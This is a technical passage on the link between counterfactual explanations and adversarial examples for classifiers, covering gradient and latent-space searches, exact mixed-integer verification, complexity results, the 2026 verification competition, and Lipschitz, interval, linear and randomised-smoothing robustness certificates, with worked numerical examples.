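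C-CHVAE keeps protected features, such as race, fixed. It uses a variational autoencoder, which learns its encoder and decoder together. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed natural adversarial examples in 2018, used a generative adversarial network and trained the encoder separately. In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns to produce data that a second network, trained to distinguish real data from generated data, classifies as real. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods' objectives coincide if there are no protected features and both use the same encoder and decoder.

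Even then, the two methods can return different inputs. Both sample random codes around z and widen the radius until a code decodes to a flip, so they may find flips in different directions. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the results differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two methods found their flips and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify the distance between two codes. If L is 2 and both methods succeed at a radius of 0.5, their results may be up to 2 apart.

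### Tests on income, bail and credit data

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran all five methods on three datasets. Adult contains 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers bail decisions for 10,000 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. They looked for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one.

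They compared the results using a match measure and rank correlation. Two results match if their l2 distance, divided by the square root of the number of features, is below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. (The two results for the loan applicant at λ = 1 give 0.077/√2 = 0.054, so they match at 0.1 but not at 0.05.) Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the features' changes, with 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated ones. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the change, so (1.2, 1.6) and (0.3, 0.4) have a rank correlation of 1 even though they are 1.5 apart.

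The table gives the average rank correlations, with logistic regression first and the neural network second.

| Pair of methods | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Wachter and natural adversarial examples | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.71 |
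| C-CHVAE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.86, 0.70 | 0.52, 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.72 |

Methods that search in the same way produce closely correlated outputs (0.88 or more), whether they are meant to explain or to attack. When one method searches the inputs directly and the other searches latent codes, the correlation falls to between 0.44 and 0.86. The match measure shows the same pattern. In these tests, the way a method searched affected its output much more than its purpose did.

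The agreement between the two latent-space methods is less impressive because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both the same autoencoder. That meets one of the conditions under which the objectives coincide, but Zhao and colleagues' original attack used a different kind of model. The correlations for logistic regression are, if anything, lower than expected. The model's score is exactly linear, so Wachter's algorithm, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack should all move along w, and their results should have a rank correlation of exactly 1. The measured values are 0.88 to 0.95, presumably because of practical details such as searches stopping early or the attack's limits on feature values.

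Although Wachter and colleagues recommend weighted l1 distance, the theory and the experiments use only l2. They also let every feature change, including ones that a person cannot alter, such as age. For the refused applicant, the nearest counterfactual under unweighted l1 is two and a half more years in the job at the same income, which is 1.5 away from DeepFool's l2 result. An applicant who cannot change their income gets the same counterfactual, and so the same gap. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that one can handle fixed features by taking the gradient only over those that can change. The methods then agree again if the attack has the same restriction.

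The results hold for neural networks only to the extent that the score is roughly linear between the original input and the flip. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked their bounds for these networks using linear approximations and found no violations, but this is weak evidence because the bounds are so loose.

### Newer attacks

Wachter's algorithm, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack now matter mainly as the starting points of this work. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. It recorded the smallest change that any attack found for each image, then scored every attack by how close it came to these best results across all distances. An attack that always matched them would score 100%.

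On CIFAR-10, two implementations of DeepFool scored 41% and 32% under l2, where the leaders scored 93%. The Carlini–Wagner attack was among the worst under l∞, at 63%, though it normally takes many more steps than the benchmark allowed. These attacks came first:

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero | σ-zero |
| l1 | PDPGD | APGD |
| l2 | DDN, level with APGD | DDN |
| l∞ | APGD, targeted version | APGD, targeted version |

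DDN stands for "decoupling direction and norm". It takes only the direction of each step from the gradient and controls the distance from the original separately. APGD fixes a maximum distance and looks for the worst error within it. To find the smallest change with APGD, Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved the distance until they had one at which the attack succeeded and one at which it failed, then bisected the interval between them.

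Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step size. This helps when the network is very confident and the gradient is almost zero, a problem Carlini and Wagner described. The leading attacks also reduce their step size as the search proceeds.

The implementation also made a large difference. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 91%, but a version in another library scored 26%. That version restarted the search five times and used up its passes before it could try smaller distances.

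No attack scored 100%, which suggests combining several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build combinations by repeatedly adding whichever attack brings the largest improvement per pass through the network. They tested these on 13 defended classifiers not used to choose the attacks, and compared them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under l2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 classifiers, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under l1, it did so on 8 classifiers with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. They measure success against the best result from their own pool of attacks, but a closer flip may exist that none of those attacks found.

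These comparisons score methods only on distance, so they are a poor guide to choosing a method for explanations. In the example with the generative model, the latent-space search would score worse for returning a counterfactual at distance 2.24 when there is one at 2, even though it excluded the closer one because its combination of income and time in the job was implausible.

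## Computing the exact distance

A gradient search cannot show that the input it finds is the nearest one that changes the classifier's prediction. Exact methods can, because they account for every input within a given distance. Continuous features allow infinitely many such inputs, so no method can test them one by one. Many classifiers are piecewise linear, however, so an exact method can rule out a whole linear region at a time.

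### A network with one input

In most of the networks that researchers verify, the pieces come from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so at any moment it is either on or off. Here is the score of a network with one input and three ReLUs:

s(x) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The classifier gives label A if the score is above 0 and label B otherwise. At x = 0 the score is 1, so the label is A.

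The slope of the score at 0 is −0.5, so the score falls as x increases, and a gradient search moves right. It reaches a score of 0 at x = 2. DeepFool gets there in one step (before adding its final 2%) because the score is linear from x = 0 to x = 2. The score rises to the left of 0, reaching 1.25 at x = −0.5. There the third unit switches on and the score drops steeply, reaching 0 at x = −1. The nearest flip is therefore at distance 1, half as far away as the one the gradient search finds.

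Wachter's random starting points could help here, since a search that starts below −0.5 can find the flip at −1. But finding that flip doesn't rule out a closer one.

### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

An exact solver can determine whether there is a flip within ε. The halving search described earlier uses these answers to narrow the range containing r(x), but it needs an upper limit to start from. Mohammadi and colleagues get one by starting with a very small ε and doubling it until the solver finds a flip.

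For the one-input network, suppose ε starts at 0.1. The answer is no at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and yes at 1.6. Repeatedly halving the interval between 0.8 and 1.6 gives a yes at 1.2, a yes at 1.0, a no at 0.9 and a no at 0.95. After nine queries, r(0) must lie between 0.95 and 1. Every yes also comes with a flip, which can speed up the search. If the solver returns x = −1.1 at ε = 1.2, the upper bound falls to 1.1.

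Attack researchers have used the same procedure. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues took ten images of handwritten digits and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find an initial adversarial example for each of the nine other labels. They then looked for closer ones under both l1 and l∞ with Reluplex, an early exact solver for ReLU networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this as a binary search that called Reluplex at each step. When Reluplex timed out, they kept the smallest distance found so far, which is only an upper bound on the minimum.

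The search can be useful even if the solver is inexact. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) runs the search twice, doubling and halving ε each time. It uses an attack to get an upper bound on the distance and a simplified version of the network to get a lower bound.

### Encoding a ReLU

To use a solver, one must first write the network as a list of constraints. A common format is the mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. A ReLU is linear when it is on and when it is off, but not across both states, so the encoding gives each unit a binary variable δ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

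Let z be the unit's input and a its output, and suppose we know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Mohammadi and colleagues take the following constraints from Tjeng and colleagues' work on verification:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The two values of δ correspond to the two cases of a ReLU. If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 gives a = 0.

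The full program for the one-input network has these constraints for each of its three units, with inputs x, −x and −x − 0.5. It also requires x to lie between −ε and ε and the score to be at most 0. If some choice of values satisfies all the constraints, its value of x is a flip; otherwise, there is no flip within ε.

The three units have eight on/off settings, but only three are possible here, because x and −x cannot both be positive and the third unit can be on only when the second is. The table gives the lowest score for each possible setting.

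| Units that are on | Range of x | Score | Lowest, ε = 0.8 | Lowest, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to ε | 1 − 0.5x | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | −0.5 to 0 | 1 − 0.5x | 1 | 1 |
| Second and third | −ε to −0.5 | 2.5 + 2.5x | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At ε = 0.8 the score never falls below 0.5, so the solver reports no flip. At ε = 1.2 the score falls to −0.5 at x = −1.2, so the solver reports a flip and may return any input from −1.2 to −1.

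### Why bounds on each unit matter

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ switch settings, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a solver cannot try them all. Good values of l and u reduce the work in two ways.

The range of a unit's input can determine in advance whether the unit is on or off. At ε = 0.4, the input to the third unit lies between −0.9 and −0.1, so the unit is always off and needs no switch. At ε = 0.8, the range is −1.3 to 0.3, so the solver has to consider both on and off. This is why Mohammadi and colleagues start with a small ε. If the solver finds no counterfactual within ε, they also restrict the next query to distances between the old ε and the new one, which keeps the ranges narrow.

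Tight bounds also help with the switches that remain. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that they can solve quickly. If this looser problem contains no flip, the exact one doesn't either. With the bounds −1.3 and 0.3, a unit whose input is 0 can have an output of at most 0.24 in the looser problem, although the true output is 0. With bounds of −10 and 10, the output could be as high as 5, and the looser problem would contain many flips that don't exist.

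The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which combines the worst cases of the previous layer. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example where these bounds are too loose. Two inputs lie between −1 and 2. One unit adds them, another adds them and reverses the sign, and the output is the sum of the two units. Ignoring ReLUs, the output is always 0. But interval arithmetic puts the first unit between −2 and 4, the second between −4 and 2, and the output between −6 and 6, because it assumes the two units can reach their extremes independently. Mohammadi and colleagues instead solve two small linear programs for each unit, one for its largest value and one for its smallest, subject to all the constraints from earlier layers. In the example, this gives the correct output of 0.

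### Limits on what can change

An exact solver computes r(x; P) directly by adding constraints that describe the permitted set P. If age can only go up, the new age must be at least the old one. If the bank's form accepts only whole years, the new age must also be a whole number. A feature with several categories, such as type of employment, gets one variable per category, each 0 or 1, and these must add up to 1. An ordered feature, such as level of education, gets one variable per level, and a level's variable can be 1 only if the variable for the level below it is also 1. Because category variables can only be 0 or 1, the solver cannot return a race of 0.3, like the one in Wachter and colleagues' law school example.

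The same approach can produce several different explanations. After finding the nearest counterfactual, Mohammadi and colleagues require the next one to be at least a fixed distance from it, and solve again. Each additional counterfactual makes the program larger and slower to solve.

Plausibility is harder to express than a person's age, but it can sometimes be done. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a method by Parmentier and Vidal for tree ensembles, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. The method adds a second set of trees that detects unusual inputs, and the solver may return only counterfactuals that the second set classifies as normal.

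### Nearest counterfactuals for small networks

Karimi and colleagues had already computed nearest counterfactuals with a method called MACE (2020). It expresses the classifier, the distance and any other restrictions as one logical formula, and uses a general-purpose logic solver inside a binary search. Vidal and Ferry note that the method works for any classifier that can be written with linear arithmetic and if-then rules. But it was very slow for neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the solver might never finish even on a network with 20 units.

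Mohammadi and colleagues adapted network verification tools to the same task, in three versions. MIP-SAT keeps MACE's logic solver but first removes every ReLU whose state the bounds determine. MIP-EXP answers each yes-or-no question with a mixed-integer program and stops as soon as the score crosses 0. MIP-OBJ minimises the distance directly, so it needs no outer search.

They tested these on Adult (51 inputs), COMPAS (7 inputs) and a credit dataset (20 inputs). The main networks had two layers of 10 ReLUs, and each comparison used 500 people. All three versions found counterfactuals at about the same distances as MACE, as they should if all the methods are exact, and took much less time. With l2 distance on Adult and the credit data, MIP-EXP and MIP-OBJ found counterfactuals where neither MACE nor MIP-SAT could. The run-time comparison probably understates the improvement, because it includes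 only people for whom every method finished.

The comparison with gradient search used DiCE, a popular method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan. It measured closeness by l1 distance, the only distance DiCE supports. On the same small networks, the mixed-integer programs were faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. They also returned a counterfactual for everyone, while DiCE failed for 2 of the 500 people in the Adult dataset.

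This advantage shrinks as networks grow. For Adult and the credit data, DiCE's run time grew more slowly with network size, although its counterfactuals remained much further away. The guarantee of perfect coverage also failed in practice. On COMPAS, with networks of increasing depth, average coverage was 99.1% for MIP-OBJ, 96.4% for DiCE and 93.7% for MIP-EXP. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the failures of their own methods to numerical errors, which build up when a program has many variables that depend on one another across several layers. Exactness therefore depends on the accuracy of the solver's arithmetic, and running the classifier on the result is a useful check of its label.

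### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex could take a few hours to verify a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units at a single data point. By 2020, exact verifiers could handle networks with about 10,000 units in roughly six layers if the networks had not been specially trained, according to the survey *SoK* (2020).

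The best current evidence comes from an annual competition, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 queries. Each query gives a network, a range of inputs and a property, and the verifier has to prove that the property holds across the range or find a counterexample within a time limit. For robustness queries, a counterexample is an input that flips the network's classification. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108.

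The leading verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute quick bounds on the network's output over the whole range of inputs. If these bounds don't settle the query, the verifiers split it into cases, for example one where a certain ReLU is on and one where it is off, and compute tighter bounds for each. They run many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks.

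| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Networks trained for certification | not stated | 60 | 63% |

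The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs each, and verifying networks of this size could once take hours. PyRAT, one of three verifiers that settled all 186 queries, took less than three seconds on many of them.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a query is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's units can vary only slightly. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

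The percentages also depend on how the queries were chosen. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the designers left out images that a quick bound could certify. The benchmark of networks trained for certification deliberately includes many hard cases. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 unselected images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network.

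Each query in these results tests one fixed ε. Finding r(x) takes several queries, and the later ones tend to be harder. In the one-input network, the lowest score is 0.5 at ε = 0.8 but only 0.125 at ε = 0.95, so the bounds have to be four times as accurate to rule out a flip. These difficulties are minor for networks with a few dozen units, like those in Mohammadi and colleagues' main experiments, but computing the exact distance for a large image classifier is still often infeasible.

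### Which classifiers are hard

How quickly the computation time grows with a classifier's size depends on the type of classifier. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney collect the known results. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a yes answer can be checked in polynomial time.

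| Classifier | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial |
| Single decision tree | polynomial |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |
| k-nearest neighbours, l2, continuous features | polynomial |
| k-nearest neighbours, l1, continuous features | NP-complete |
| k-nearest neighbours, binary features | NP-complete |

The exact distance is easy to compute for a single decision tree because each leaf covers a box-shaped set of inputs. One can compute the distance from x to every box with a different label and take the smallest, so a tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 calculations. In an ensemble, the label depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, the same as the number of on/off settings for 300 ReLUs, although many are impossible.

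*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* gives results for nearest-neighbour classifiers that depend on how distance is measured. Suppose the classifier copies the label of the single closest stored example. Under l2, a flat boundary separates the inputs closer to one example from those closer to another. The inputs closer to a given example than to any example with the original label therefore form a convex region with flat sides, and finding the nearest point in such a region is easy. One can do this for each example with a different label and keep the closest result. Under l1, the boundaries bend, so the regions may not be convex and this method no longer works.

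Restrictions on the counterfactual can make an easy problem hard. Even for a linear classifier, the problem is NP-complete if the counterfactual must also pass a plausibility test computed by a ReLU network.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, and many practical cases are much easier. Vidal and Ferry report that mixed-integer solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. They also describe several exact methods for tree ensembles. Constraint programming, which narrows each variable's possible values by logical deduction, seems the most versatile.

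### Why a flip is easier to check than a certificate

Computing a network's score at x = −1.2 can show that it has a flip within 1.2 of x = 0. Checking a flip takes one run of the classifier and one distance calculation, regardless of the network's size or how hard the flip was to find. A flip is therefore a short proof that the classifier is not robust at that distance.

A proof of robustness has to cover every input in range. For ε = 0.8, the three rows of the table above are such a proof. For a large network, the table could have too many rows to write out. Some proofs are short, such as the one-line argument that the first bank's refusal stands for any change below 2.5. But nobody knows how to write a short proof for every robust ReLU network. If every such network had one, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most researchers doubt this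 too.

The competition checks counterexamples but not proofs that none exist. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on it. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other verifier settled more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries, which is a reason for caution about its perfect score. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

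Rounding errors can undermine either kind of answer. The flip at x = −1 has a score of exactly 0, so a tiny error could change its label. *SoK* describes findings that rounding led some supposedly exact verifiers to give wrong answers, and that an attacker could exploit this. In 2026 the competition's organisers stopped accepting counterexamples even slightly outside the permitted input range. They still gave full points for a counterexample whose outputs missed the required values by up to 0.0001, but did not let it overrule another verifier's proof.

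### Hardness of approximation

Artelt and colleagues prove that a problem related to finding the nearest counterfactual is hard even to approximate. The problem is to minimise Wachter's penalised objective, with λ multiplying the distance term, over inputs with binary features. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, for tree ensembles and for nearest-neighbour models.

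The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Artelt and colleagues turn any such formula into a network that outputs 0 for inputs that make the formula true and a very large value for all others, and they request an output of 0.

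Suppose there are 20 features, changing each one adds 1 to the objective, and λ = 1. If the formula has a solution, the best value of the objective is at most 20, since the error is 0 and at most 20 features change. A method that is always within a factor of 1,024 of the best value must then return an input with a value of at most 20,480. But if the network's output is at least 145 for every non-solution, the squared error alone is at least 21,025. The method would have to return a solution whenever there is one, so it would solve 3-SAT.

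The enormous factor in this theorem comes almost entirely from the prediction error, not the distance. The hard part is finding any input with the requested output, however far away. The same difficulty arises when only distance is considered, if the method must return a flip whenever one exists. In practice, though, a flip is often easy to find. For a refused applicant, the record of anyone the bank accepted is a flip, if it lies in the permitted set.

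When only distance matters, a known flip in this setting cannot be exponentially farther away than the nearest one. With 20 yes-or-no features and a distance that counts how many change, every flip is between 1 and 20 away, so any flip is at most 20 times as far away as the nearest. Artelt and colleagues point out that a small enough λ reduces their objective to minimising cost alone, but the general problem can be harder to approximate than this special case.

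For distance alone, Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result by Weng and colleagues about ReLU networks and l1 distance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 6.9. This limit is much weaker than 2^p(n), but it still rules out a fast method that guarantees a counterfactual at most twice as far away as the nearest. Artelt and colleagues' own theorems do not cover continuous features, such as income, and the paper describes the complexity of that case as largely unexplored.

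## Using the distance for robustness certification

Computing r(x) exactly is infeasible for most large networks, but certification needs only a lower bound, which a certificate proves. The distance from x to any counterfactual is an upper bound. The interval between the two bounds narrows when someone proves a larger lower bound or finds a closer counterfactual. A search that finds no closer counterfactual leaves the interval unchanged.

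The bracket also helps catch mistakes. If one result is a certificate for distance 3 and another is a counterfactual at distance 2, either one of them is wrong or they use different distances, permitted sets or classifiers.

### A bracket for the one-input network

The small network with one input and three ReLUs gives x = 0 a score of 1. The table lists four lower bounds alongside the distances that the exact solver and the gradient search found.

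| Method | Distance | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, multiplied layer by layer | 0.19 | lower bound |
| Lipschitz bound from the steepest slope | 0.4 | lower bound |
| Interval bounds | 0.71 | lower bound |
| Linear bounds | 1 | lower bound |
| Exact solver | 1 | r(x) |
| Gradient search | 2 | upper bound |

With only the steepest slope and the gradient search, we would know that r(x) lies between 0.4 and 2.

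### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the fastest rate at which it can change. If the input moves by a distance t, the score changes by at most Lt, so a score of 1 cannot reach 0 within a distance less than 1/L. The one-input network's steepest slope is 2.5, to the left of x = −0.5, so the certificate is 1/2.5 = 0.4. This is smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary because the calculation uses the steepest slope from the start, whereas the score rises as x moves from 0 to −0.5.

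Repeating the calculation at other inputs can close the gap. The first certificate covers everything from −0.4 to 0.4. At x = −0.4 the score is 1.2, which covers another 0.48, as far as −0.88. There the score is 0.3, which covers another 0.12 and reaches −1. Three similar steps to the right pass 1, so six quick calculations certify every distance below 1. With hundreds of features, however, the number of inputs needed to cover the surrounding region becomes far too large to be practical.

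For a deep network, even L is usually unknown. The standard estimate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the one-input network, the first layer turns x into x, −x and −x − 0.5, which stretches any change by √3 ≈ 1.73. The ReLUs never stretch a change. The last layer has the weights −0.5, 0.5 and −3, and stretches a change by at most their Euclidean norm, 3.08. The product is 5.34, so the certificate shrinks to 0.19. The product is accurate only if the change that one layer amplifies most is also the one that the next layer amplifies most. This is rarely true, and the error compounds over many layers.

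The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers avoid this by designing layers with a constant of at most 1. For example, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so any number of such layers still has a constant of at most 1. Some methods add a penalty during training that keeps the weights close to orthogonal. Others compute the weights from unrestricted parameters using a formula that guarantees the limit, or adjust each training step to keep the weights orthogonal. Training must also push the scores of different labels apart, because even with a constant of 1, a tiny lead for the top label gives a certificate that is correct but useless.

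With several labels, what matters is the lead of the winning score over each of the others. Under l2, Brau and colleagues give the certificate as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

Here L limits how far the whole list of scores can move. The factor of √2 arises because one score can fall while another rises. A network with L = 1 and a lead of 1 therefore has a certificate of 0.71.

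Using one constant L for all labels can make the certified radius smaller than the true distance. In the earlier linear example, label A's score exceeded B's by 1 and C's by 2, the corresponding weight differences had lengths 0.5 and 4, and the nearest flip was at distance 0.5. The difference of length 4 means that L is at least 4/√2, so this formula certifies at most 0.25. Computing a radius for each rival label separately and taking the smallest, as before, gives the exact distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also takes the smallest radius over all rival labels.

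Once a network's Lipschitz constant is known, computing a certificate requires only a single run of the network. Computing one for a counterfactual shows how far that input can be disturbed before it loses its new label. Brau and colleagues also describe classifiers whose score equals the distance to the boundary, so the certificate is r(x) itself. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

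### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bounds start from a proposed distance and calculate the range of every unit in turn. For the one-input network and ε = 0.8, x lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The first two ReLUs then output between 0 and 0.8, and the third between 0 and 0.3. To find the lowest possible score, we take the worst value of each:

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.3.

The result is negative, so this calculation can neither rule out a flip nor show that there is one. In fact, the score never falls below 0.5 in this range. A verifier that can end with "unknown" is called incomplete, while a complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. For any ε above 0.5, the interval bound on the score is 2.5 − 3.5ε, which stays positive up to ε = 0.71.

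The bound fails at 0.8 because it combines a value of 0.8 for the first ReLU, reached only at x = 0.8, with a value of 0.3 for the third, reached only at x = −0.8. Splitting the range at 0 removes this impossible combination and raises the certificate to 0.83. Splitting again at −0.5 raises it to 0.92, and further splits bring it as close to 1 as we like. This procedure, called branch and bound, turns an incomplete method into a complete one, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

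Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on x. They replace every ReLU that could be on or off with a straight line that lies above or below it throughout the range. For ε = 0.8, three such lines are

- ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.4
- ReLU(−x) ≥ −x
- ReLU(−x − 0.5) ≤ 0.15 − 0.1875x.

The first and third ReLUs lower the score, so they need upper lines. The second raises it, so it needs a lower line. Substituting these lines into the formula shows that the score is at least 0.35 − 0.1875x. This bound is at least 0.2 for x between −0.8 and 0.8, so there is no flip within a distance of 0.8. The same construction certifies every distance below 1 without splitting.

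That result depends on a good choice of lines. 0 is also a valid lower bound for the second ReLU, but using it instead of −x reduces the certificate to 0.83. In deeper networks, the errors from one layer's lines carry over into the next, so even well-chosen lines usually leave a gap. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, therefore combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

### Certificates from random noise

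Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. It replaces the classifier f with a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that f gives most often. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who published the method in 2019, with the strongest known l2 radius. Suppose f gives the top label with probability p₁ under noise of standard deviation σ, and no other label with a probability above p₂. No input within an l2 distance of

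R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then change the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certificate is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the input's side of the boundary, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations from it, which is a distance of 0.64 when the noise has standard deviation 0.5. Moving the input 0.64 straight towards the boundary puts it where the two labels tie. With any other boundary shape, the top label's probability cannot fall faster than this. The argument does not depend on network size, which is why smoothing works for networks too large for other certificates.

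In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to choose the label and another 10,000 to compute a lower limit on its probability, with a 0.1% chance of error. The certificate is then σΦ⁻¹(lower limit), and the classifier abstains if the limit is below 0.5. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.890, so the certificate for σ = 0.5 is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 that a probability of exactly 0.9 would give. Even if all 10,000 agree, the certificate cannot exceed 1.6. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify.

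The certificate applies to g, and f may still have counterfactuals inside the certified radius. Suppose f has one input and gives label B between 0.1 and 0.2 and label A everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, about 7.6% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so A has a probability of 0.924 and the certified radius is 0.72. But f changes to B at a distance of 0.1. That change is a valid counterfactual for f but not for g, which returns A for every input. An organisation that uses the smoothed classifier therefore has to search for explanations on g, which is slow because every step requires many runs of f.

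### Changing the norm

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives l2 certificates, whereas much security research uses l∞ and many explanations use l1. Inequalities between the norms convert a certificate from one to another. The l∞ size of a change is never more than its l2 size, which is never more than its l1 size. With n features, l1 is at most √n times l2, and l2 is at most √n times l∞. An l2 certificate of ε therefore also covers every change with l1 size up to ε or l∞ size up to ε/√n.

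| Original certificate | Under l1 | Under l2 | Under l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | ε | ε/√n | ε/n |
| l2 | ε | ε | ε/√n |
| l∞ | ε | ε | ε |

With two features, converting the radius from one norm to another loses little. The second bank's refused applicant has an l2 radius of 2, which converts to 2 under l1 and 1.41 under l∞. The true radii are 2.5 and 1.43.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so converting from l2 to l∞ divides the certificate by 55. The certificate of 0.64 becomes 0.0115, or about three of the 255 brightness levels. A common benchmark allows every pixel to change by eight levels, which would require an l2 certificate of 1.74, more than smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies can give. For a standard ImageNet image, with 150,528 features, an l2 certificate of 1 covers less than one brightness level. Despite this loss, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers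 via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that Yang and colleagues achieved state-of-the-art l∞ certificates by converting l2 ones.

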